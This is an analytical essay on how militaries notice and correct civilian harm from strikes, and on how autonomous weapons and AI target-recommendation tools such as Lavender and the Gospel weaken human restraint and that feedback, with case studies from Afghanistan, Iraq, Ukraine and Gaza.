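# How civilian harm changes military targeting, and what autonomous weapons do to that feedback

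## How harm to civilians can change later attacks

Civilian harm is death, injury or loss that a military operation causes to civilians, lawfully or not. Armed forces limit it partly by planning attacks carefully and partly by learning from attacks that went wrong. That learning depends on people, who have to find out that civilians were harmed, work out why, and get those who choose targets to act differently. A corrective loop is this process, in which harm from one attack changes which later attacks are made or how they are carried out.

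Software now helps choose targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US military is reorganising around such weapons. Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a December 2026 memo set deadlines for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. A weapon that needs fewer people may also leave fewer people to notice a mistake, feel responsible for it or change their minds. How much that matters depends on what those people do now, most of which can be illustrated with a single planned air strike.

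### One planned air strike

In slides on targeting, Van Hoofstat (2017) shows a sample card for one target, a headquarters whose loss would make it harder for an armed force to attack civilians in Tripoli. The card is a few lines long, but each line takes a lot of staff work to produce.

The work starts with intelligence, in this case reports from human sources and intercepted signals, which analysts store in a target folder. Under *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on choosing and attacking targets, a board then validates the target. It checks that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may use its weapons. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places, such as schools and hospitals, that the force may not attack without special authority. Outside intelligence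 agencies can vet the folder by checking whether the building is what the analysts think it is. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity, so for many targets no outside agency checks the analysts' identification.

The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm that the attack will do to civilians and civilian property. Trained staff work through it in levels. On Van Hoofstat's slides, the first four levels have shrinking distances, from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4. Broadly, a target clears a level if nothing civilian stands within the danger area. Otherwise it goes on to the next level, where the analysts assume a more specific weapon and a more careful way of using it. At level 5 they estimate the number of casualties. The headquarters is a level 5 case. Its card reads "D:250, N:12", apparently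 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and permits an attack only at night, which cuts the expected casualties by 95 per cent.

A commander then approves or refuses the strike. Under US doctrine, the casualty figure alone may not determine that decision, and if the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. Planners assign an aircraft and a weapon (here the Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb). The crew attacks, or breaks off if the scene below no longer matches the plan.

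After an attack, the military carries out a battle damage assessment to check what the weapon hit and with what effect. Commanders use it mainly to judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. An aerial picture of a collapsed roof may be enough for that purpose, but it does not show who was under the roof. The military can therefore miss civilian deaths even when every stage goes as the manual intends.

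Only planned targets go through this whole process. Forces also attack targets of opportunity, which appear during current operations, usually within the 24-hour period already under way. They have much less time to answer the same questions about these targets.

### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, places three duties on those who plan and carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

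Allies differ over the details of target selection. In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) directs commanders who can choose between targets of similar military value to attack the one with the least risk of collateral damage. The United States entered a reservation, stating that it "does not subscribe to the language as drafted".

Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike can kill many civilians without breaking the law. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction to all US commands on preventing and handling such harm, states that harm does not necessarily indicate a violation. Investigators who look only for crimes will close the file on a lawful strike, although the same cause may kill again the following week. Past harm also affects what an attacker can reasonably expect. If a commander's last three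 night strikes on headquarters buildings killed families asleep in the basement, that commander can no longer read "N:12" on a fourth card with the same confidence.

### Restraint and correction

People limit civilian harm in two ways. Before an attack, they can show restraint by refusing a target, choosing a smaller bomb or waiting for night. After an attack, they can correct their methods, which protects people who would otherwise have died in later attacks. Correction mostly works by improving later restraint, but a force can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, it may plan each strike scrupulously but never learn that it underestimates civilian harm.

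Correction takes six steps. The 2023 instruction provides for each of them in some form.

1. Notice the harm. Somebody connects dead or injured civilians with a particular attack. US units are to report any sign of civilian casualties to a civilian harm assessment cell, a staff at the command that also collects information from aid organisations, news media, social media and local people.
2. Explain it. Assessors who had no direct part in the attack judge whether it "more likely than not" caused the harm, and how.
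3. Answer for it. The people and institutions responsible acknowledge what they did. The instruction provides for condolences, payments and medical care, and sends suspected crimes to separate investigators.
4. Change the rule. A commander alters something that binds later attacks. It may be an entry on the no-strike list or a tactical directive, an order that narrows how troops may use force in a campaign, like those in Afghanistan after General Stanley McChrystal took command in 2009 and, as Garamone recounts in *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*, made protecting civilians a paramount objective.
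5. Carry the change to those who choose targets. A new rule or a corrected map does nothing until the analysts and crews have it, the step at issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.
6. Check that harm fell. Somebody compares the harm before and after the change, and allows for any change in the number and kind of attacks. The instruction gives the nearest thing to this task to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which watches trends and reviews whether commands have acted on earlier recommendations.

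Real cases do not always follow this order. US commanders may offer condolences before an assessment is complete, and a commander can suspend a type of strike on suspicion alone.

The definition of harm used at the first step affects whether later attacks change. The Department of Defense counts civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects, and considers wider effects, such as the loss of essential services, only "to the extent practicable". The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, criticises this definition as too narrow. For example, if a strike cuts the power to a water plant and people fall ill a month later, a cell that counts only blast casualties has nothing to explain and no reason to change anything. The standard of proof at the second step is less strict. Assessors can find that a strike probably killed civilians without imagery of the site, which is sensible because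 often nobody can visit.

Nearly all of this is policy rather than law, unlike the three legal duties. The department says in the instruction that its requirements do not reflect a belief that treaties or customary law demand them. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise describes the instruction as a unilateral effort that civil society pushed hard for.

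A government can end a civilian-protection programme that it adopted on its own. The Department of Defense's *Improving Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2022), the memo that preceded the US programme, called the work "a strategic and a moral imperative". The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the harm of the following year. Rose and Allam reported in August 2026, in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the backlash might bring part of the programme back. Those deaths alone do not show how much harm the programme would have prevented, because the United States also went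 to war with Iran in that period. The instruction is best read as a description of how the feedback should work.

### An invented calculation

A chain of steps loses cases at every link. Suppose that 80 strikes harm civilians, and that the force notices half of them, explains half of those it notices and acts on half of those it explains. (These numbers are invented.) It notices 40, explains 20 and acts on 10:

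½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

One harmful strike in eight leads to a change. If the people who choose targets hear about only half of these changes, one harmful strike in sixteen leads to a change they know about.

Improving only one step has a limited effect. A force that noticed all 80 strikes, with the other two shares still at a half, would act on 20 of them. Perfecting either of the other steps instead would also raise the result to no more than one in four. Better surveillance may therefore leave a force with many records of harm that nobody has explained.

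Counting strikes can also mislead, because one notorious case can change the rules for everybody and so affect many later strikes. The US instruction of 2023 is an example. According to Military Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023), reviews in 2021 of mistaken attacks on civilians in Syria inspired the instruction, which applied from the top of the Pentagon down to the services and regional commands. A handful of cases thus led to rules that could affect a very large number of later attacks.

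Suppose that one outdated map causes ten strikes to go wrong, and that each strike has a one-in-eight chance, an invented figure, of leading to a correction of the map. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one strike leads to a correction is 1 − (⅞)¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. They are seldom independent, because whatever hides one strike, such as a district that no reporter can enter, tends to hide others nearby. The true probability may therefore be far lower. Publicity is also a poor guide to how common a cause is. The most publicised strike may have had an unusual cause, and a rule written in response may not address the ordinary ones. A fairer measure of a correction process is how many recurring causes it finds and how many later attacks each correction affects.

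### Three degrees of automation

Machines can be used at several points in this process. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. One example is the Maven Smart System, AI-supported software that the US military uses to assemble intelligence and manage targets. Such software might have put the Tripoli headquarters at the top of a list, but a commander would still have had to approve the strike.

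A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some ships carry supervised guns to defend against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at each one. A fully autonomous weapon needs no supervision. Some loitering munitions come close to this. They circle an area until their sensors find a target, such as a radar, and then dive into it.

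The boundaries between these categories are not firm. The working definition in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which includes supervised weapons. The ICRC also discusses sentry guns that can identify targets alone. As far as it knew in 2018, every such gun in service still needed a person to authorise fire remotely, though some reportedly had an autonomous mode. Changing that setting would be enough to change the gun's category. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means even as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons. It is safer to ask whether a particular system needs a person to approve the target, strikes unless a person vetoes it, or strikes without any human action.

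How much of the targeting decision a system makes determines whom an investigator can question afterwards. If it only supports decisions, a person approved the target and can give reasons. The operator of a supervised weapon can explain only why they did not stop it, and may have had only a few seconds to do so. The person who activated a fully autonomous weapon chose an area, a period and a type of target but, as the ICRC points out, could not know exactly when, where or why the resulting attack would happen.

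Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that greater precision and reliability could spare civilians. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), however, states that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risk to civilians. This dispute is mostly about restraint, meaning the harm a weapon does or avoids in a given attack. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than human crews and still be worse for correction if nobody could explain those mistakes and they were repeated as a result.

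## Deciding whether to fire

Unless a weapon is autonomous, a person such as a pilot, drone operator or patrol leader has to fire it. That person has the last chance to spare civilians the planners overlooked, and is often the first able to report hitting them. A targeting rule, whether on a card or in software, defines targets in advance, but the person firing may see that it does not fit the situation and hold fire even when the rule permits the shot. People also sometimes shoot the wrong target, by mistake or out of anger, so the case for keeping them in this role depends on how they behave in practice.

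### What a person can add to a rule

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later led the group that drafted Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, gives a much-discussed example in *Army of None* (2018). In the spring of 2004, his sniper team was watching infiltration routes on the Afghan-Pakistani border when villagers spotted it. A girl of five or six came up the mountain with two goats and slowly circled the soldiers, glancing at them. They took her for a Taliban scout, and later realized that the chirping they had heard was her radio. Fighters arrived soon after she left, and after a gunfight the team had to call for extraction.

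Back at their safe house, the soldiers discussed what they would do next time. They thought they might catch anyone who came that close and search them for a radio. Nobody raised the idea of shooting the girl. Scharre believes shooting her would have been wrong but lawful, because she was helping the enemy fight and the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants. He argues that a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her.

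Both halves of that claim need qualifying. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but there is no consensus on what direct participation means, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges in *Losing Humanity* (2012). What a machine would have done depends on its program. A force could forbid its weapons to attack children, just as rules of engagement often permit less than the law does. But somebody would have to anticipate the case, and the weapon would have to recognise a child. The soldiers needed no such rule. Because they held their fire, the girl was able to give away their position, and within hours they were working out how to avoid this happening again without harming anyone, which is a small example of a corrective loop.

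Human Rights Watch argues more generally that soldiers can identify with the people in front of them, and that this empathy makes them reluctant to kill. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a weapon's sensors might register two armed people and a third running towards it. In another, a child points a gun at a soldier, who could lawfully fire but thinks of their own children and tries to capture the child or take another route. Both examples are hypothetical, so they show how empathy could save someone but not how often it does.

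An attack in Afghanistan gives a less flattering picture, though restraint still played a part. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, describes how a special forces team in Uruzgan province was expecting an assault on 21 February 2010. A Predator drone followed two cars, later joined by a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts watching the video told the Predator crew, their only channel to the soldiers on the ground, that children were present, but the soldiers never received that information. Helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at individual people. When the pilots saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes typical of Afghan women, they stopped firing and radioed that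 they might have hit civilians.

The pilots' doubts ended the attack, but came far too late to prevent 23 civilian casualties. The pilots did begin to notice the harm, which is the first step of correction, while the helicopters were still overhead. An autonomous weapon set to destroy the same vehicles and their passengers would have needed a comparable way to detect that its target was wrong, and a way to report it.

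People can also doubt a machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, found it odd that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five. He asked the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. He then told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, though he privately put the odds of a real attack at about even. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the alarm. In Scharre's account, Petrov went with a gut feeling, but his idea of what a sensible enemy would do and the readings from a second sensor both supported it.

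Finally, people can refuse to fire. Human Rights Watch argues that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a ruler with autonomous weapons would no longer have to fear this.

### Mistakes made in good faith

Misidentification, in which forces attack civilians because they mistake them for fighters, caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to CNA. A collateral damage estimate gives little protection against this, because the civilians are the intended target.

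A later article comparing soldiers with autonomous weapons, Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban*, overstates the figure as nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war, which would include the Taliban's victims. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* cites a higher estimate by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who attributed 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification. The underlying records are patchy. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, dates reliable counts for Afghanistan only from 2009, the eighth year of the war.

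These figures are not error rates, because they leave out the times when soldiers looked at a suspicious person and rightly held fire. Forces investigate shootings much more readily than they record decisions not to shoot, so the evidence is bound to make human judgement look worse than it is, though nobody knows by how much.

The records show how reasonable a fatal mistake can seem. On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people on the next ridge who appeared to be digging and moving rocks. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week, once from near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal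 sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

Nobody in CNA's account of Kunar was enraged or indifferent. Trabucco and Heller list six ordinary features of combat that make people worse at recognising what they see: noise, heat, time pressure, lost sleep, pressure to perform and stress. Stress has the worst effect because it narrows attention and leads people to act without checking the consequences. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy are also more likely to classify an unknown vehicle as hostile. In experiments, people who had the opportunity to use a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

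Soldiers have every reason to spare their comrades but still sometimes shoot them, which suggests that compassion alone does not prevent such errors. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent.

Ray Ramos, who led a Ranger platoon, describes one such error in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009 the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, eastern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one by gunshot and one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. No civilians were involved, but the same mechanism killed the girl in Kunar. The three sources were probably not independent, either, because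 tired men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching tend to see the enemy when something moves.

A person watching a machine can fail in a similar way. On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system in Iraq misclassified a returning Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode, and within seconds the system fired and killed the pilot. CNA notes that an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but that the operator had not been monitoring that information. Petrov had also faced a false alarm with better information within reach, but he had sought it out and obtained it.

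### Anger and deliberate harm

Some of the harm that people do in war is deliberate. The US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team had surveyed troops in Iraq since 2003 and first asked them about ethics in its fourth assessment, MHAT IV, according to the US Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, and also held focus groups and interviewed commanders. The work took place between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

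About 10 per cent of those surveyed reported that they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking them, or damaging their property, without need. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. Heavy combat and signs of a mental health problem went with a similar increase. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who uses the survey as evidence of human failings in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, also lists these answers:

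| Answer in MHAT IV | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

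The survey asked about hitting and property damage, so it bears only indirectly on decisions to shoot. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit misconduct. A single survey cannot establish that anger caused the mistreatment, since hard fighting could have produced both. The figures also vary slightly between accounts. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts needless damage to property at 13 per cent and hitting or kicking at 6 per cent among the soldiers.

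Warner and colleagues then studied whether commanders could change this. After a 2007 survey gave similar results, a US general in Iraq ordered ethics training for every soldier under his command. Officers and sergeants taught their own subordinates in small groups for 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from films such as *Platoon* to start discussions. In one brigade, 397 soldiers answered the survey before the training and 421 answered it about three months afterwards. The share who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

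The study had no untrained group for comparison, so a change in the fighting may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the drop was large for such a short course, which suggests that soldiers' conduct under stress depends a good deal on what their leaders visibly expect. The strongest predictor of misconduct was how much intense combat a soldier had seen. Post-traumatic stress disorder, which commentators had blamed for some notorious crimes, did not predict misconduct once the researchers allowed for combat.

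Leaders can also push soldiers toward harming civilians. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that Russian operators of short-range drones had been hunting civilians in and around Kherson since July 2024. Unlike the soldiers in Kunar, who could not see clearly whom they were shooting, these operators followed people on live video and used it to aim the explosives they dropped on them. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more. The commission concluded that they were war crimes and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

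### Would a weapon without fear or hatred do better?

Arkin, who has also designed software to hold a weapon to the laws of war, does not expect machines to behave perfectly. The claim is that they could behave better than soldiers do, for six reasons:

1. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target.
2. Its sensors could surpass human senses.
3. It has no anger, fear or frustration to cloud its decisions.
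4. It need not force new information into an existing story, as people do under stress. Arkin believes this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988.
5. It can combine more information from more sources before it fires.
6. In a mixed team, it could monitor everyone's conduct and report abuses.

The point about self-protection is strong, since the soldiers in Kunar fired because they thought they were about to come under attack. An unmanned post could have watched for another hour and risked only equipment, if its owners were willing to lose it. The fourth point is weaker, because the Patriot system is not subject to stress and still treated a friendly jet as a missile. Several of the other points depend on software being able to tell fighters from civilians, which Arkin lists among the "daunting problems" still to solve. Ramos grants that sensors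 have improved enormously since then, but the soldiers in Kunar had to judge what five girls were doing on a ridge, and a sharper picture may or may not have helped them.

Heller says that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps negative emotions in check and acts accordingly. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists. Compassion cannot prevent a soldier from killing a civilian by mistake, because the soldier does not know that the target is a civilian. Heller argues that compassion also matters little in modern war, where a bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below. Real soldiers seem more likely to obey unlawful orders than to refuse them, while engineers could program a weapon never to attack anything it classifies as civilian.

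The evidence on misidentification supports the first of these arguments, but the argument about distance is overstated. In Uruzgan, analysts watching by video noticed the children, and pilots stopped firing when they saw the clothes. The failure was in passing the analysts' warning to the people who needed it. Heller's claim about obedience rests on the number of civilians whom soldiers deliberately murder. This number has the same gap as the misidentification figures, because quiet refusals, unlike massacres, mostly leave no evidence. The programmed safeguard works only in a force that wants it. A state that sends operators to hunt civilians will not install it, or will define "civilian" to suit itself.

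A weapon set to attack anyone who moves in a certain street does what the Kherson operators did, and needs no malice to do it, so its lack of hatred is not much comfort. The malice or recklessness lies with whoever set the rule, and nobody after them can refuse to carry it out. A machine that cannot hate also cannot relent. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, accepted that autonomous weapons would not act from revenge, panic or spite. But Heller reports that Heyns found the loss of any hope of mercy the most offensive part of dying by machine.

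It is harder to say how much mercy would be lost. Armies already train some of it out of their soldiers. Arkin repeats a well-known claim from the Second World War that only 15 per cent of the men in one set of interviews had fired at enemy positions, though 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned how those interviews were done. Heller cites a firing rate of about 90 per cent for Vietnam. Even if the older figure is far too low, soldiers' reluctance to fire is not a dependable safeguard, because training can largely overcome it.

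Mercy towards enemy soldiers can also lead to deaths. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers noticed a German who was enjoying the spring day and had forgotten that he was exposed to their fire. They scared him off rather than kill him. Their sergeant objected that the German would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant, which is reasonable on the military point. But the example concerns a combatant, so it does little to weaken the case for sparing a child with two goats or a family mistaken for a convoy.

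Ramos draws a different lesson from human error and wants a person to decide whether to fire. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In close combat on the ground, they would face scenes like a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour, while software compares inputs with statistical patterns, and that more data will not change this. Ramos would still have welcomed software that flagged contradictions in the reports that day in Khowst.

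The Khowst episode supports the first half of that claim better than the second. An experienced leader with good information made the wrong decision, and a machine that cross-checked the reports might have prevented it. The episode does not show that a machine acting alone would have done worse. Immediately after the mistake, Ramos told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, so an investigator could start from there.

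Researchers could test whether people or machines make fewer mistakes of this kind, but Trabucco and Heller complain that nobody had done so systematically. They propose breaking each decision into its parts. To spare women cutting grass, for example, a soldier or a weapon has to recognise civilian clothes, see that the women are not digging a fighting position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Researchers could measure how well soldiers and weapons do each task, and forecast how much both might improve. CNA suggests comparing how often people and machines attack the wrong target in actual use. The answer will probably differ between a submarine hunt and a village, so an overall comparison would not be very informative.

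### When people hold fire, and when they stop

Restraint is most likely when the person at the weapon has time, a clear view and the freedom to refuse. Having only one or two of these can make very little difference. The force in Uruzgan had three and a half hours, but the soldiers who called for the strike never heard about the children. The operators at Kherson had both time and a clear view.

Commanders can prepare before a mission so that troops have more time to decide whether to fire and fewer decisions to make under pressure. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan learned to place snipers in advance, so that troops in trouble had less need of artillery or bombs, and to study an area's normal daily life before judging anything there suspicious. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that leaders who encouraged "tactical patience" helped reduce civilian casualties without apparent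 harm to the mission or the force's own safety.

A clear view of a target depends on local knowledge as well as a good camera. On 12 February 2010, a US sniper in Afghanistan killed a man who had climbed out of a ditch carrying what looked like a weapon. Afghan police posted with the sniper team then realised that he was a local farmer. Their knowledge could have saved him, but nobody used it in time. Anyone with doubts needs a direct way to tell whoever fires, because a person relaying those doubts could leave out the inconvenient part.

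How free people are to refuse to fire depends on what happens to those who refuse. In MHAT IV, a third of the Marines and more than a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their leaders had made clear that they must not mistreat non-combatants. Troops who are unsure of that can hardly count on support if they decline to shoot. An operator with only seconds to veto a supervised weapon may have the right to refuse but too little time to use it.

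Restraint usually weakens before anyone commits a serious crime, and a commander or an outside reviewer can look for the signs. The first two signs below come from Warner and colleagues, and the others follow from the cases above.

- Troops curse at civilians, wreck property for no reason or kill animals. Drug and alcohol use, poor cohesion and low confidence in leaders make worse conduct more likely.
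- Soldiers say that their unit bends the rules of engagement to get the job done. In 2006, 11 per cent said that their unit modified them and 6 per cent that it ignored them.
- Descriptions of a scene become more threatening as they pass from the analysts to the people who fire.
- Crews almost never break off an attack. Excellent planning could explain that for a while, but over hundreds of attacks it is more likely that nobody is looking, or that nobody feels able to stop.

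## Approving targets that software proposes

Someone in an office approves a planned target before the crew takes off, usually without having seen the place. When analysts build a target folder by hand, they at least have to read the evidence to write it up. Decision-support software can assemble much of the case, so the approver may be the first person to think about it. In that case, approval protects civilians only if the approver can see the evidence, has time to read it and can compare it with information the software did not use.

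Most of the public evidence about this comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, though the same questions apply to the Maven Smart System, including its part in the Minab strike.

### What the approver sees

The Israeli military used the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to suggest buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender to suggest people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

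*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software data on a few confirmed militants and on a much larger number of people whose status is unknown. The software then ranks those people by how closely their data resemble the militants'. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists things that could raise such a rating, including sharing a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These signs are much weaker evidence during a bombardment, when families flee and hand phones to one another. An approver who sees only the rating cannot tell whether it reflects a call about a rocket or a second-hand phone.

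Human Rights Watch (2024) considers Lavender's criteria technically impossible to scrutinise. The Gospel's users may be better able to scrutinise its suggestions. The military told the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) that the system shows the analyst the information behind each suggestion, according to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*.

The approver also needs to know who else is in the building. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes a crude model that officers often used to estimate how many civilians were present. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023, a strike hit a house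 in a largely deserted area. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, and the model would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians nearby. But relatives had moved in, and 52 people were inside. By the survivors' count, at least 42 died.

Even a good estimate could be out of date by the time of the attack, because hours often passed after the assessment. In one case that month, the gap was seven hours, and the strike killed two women after the intended target, a money changer, had left.

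### The written rules and the reported practice

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies that software selects its targets. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst independently examines the basis of a suggestion and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm expected from that attack. The IDF also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. In an earlier reply, which The Guardian printed as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said, in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, that if anything the tools had minimised collateral damage.

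Abraham's sources described a much quicker review. About two weeks into the war, they said, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, which an officer could do by listening to the target's voice. A senior officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and felt like no more than "a stamp of approval".

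The more than 100 soldiers and officials interviewed for Kingsley's investigation described more varied practices. Some officers confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing the person talk about their role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units an entry in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

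Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, cautions in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that a 20-second check may be only one of several steps. B.'s account partly supports this, since an examination of collateral damage still had to follow. But estimating how many civilians a strike would harm does not establish whether the target is a fighter. Schmitt's point helps the military only if a second intelligence officer re-examined the identification, and Abraham's sources said nobody did so for junior targets.

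The denial about prediction is harder to accept, because in a 2023 lecture the head of data science at Unit 8200 described software that used machine learning to find "new terrorists", with staff setting the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the competing claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. Sylvia (2025) nevertheless finds it clear that the military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. The accounts are compatible if the written procedure existed but some units, under pressure for targets, did not follow it.

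### What a 10 per cent error rate means

According to Abraham, the army approved the wide use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent had some affiliation with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 had no affiliation. The number was probably higher when the list was longest. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold lets in weaker matches, so accuracy measured at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

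B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking that a target was male could not catch these errors.

Mistaken identity was only part of the danger to civilians. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the person aimed at and five bystanders, an invented number, and that the software is wrong about 10 of the 100 targets. Catching half of the errors would stop five strikes and save 30 people. Reducing the bystanders killed in every strike from five to two would save 300. The number of civilian deaths that commanders permit can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the software.

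### How the limits changed after 7 October

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Kingsley reports that at one o'clock that afternoon, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that they would hurt no civilians. The limit was sometimes five civilians and rarely reached ten.

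An order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, but the leadership removed that cap two days later. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians. Abraham's sources put the limit for attacks on junior militants at 15 or 20 civilians, and B. recalled that it dropped to five after the first week and then rose again. From 5 November, according to Kingsley, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in attacks on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

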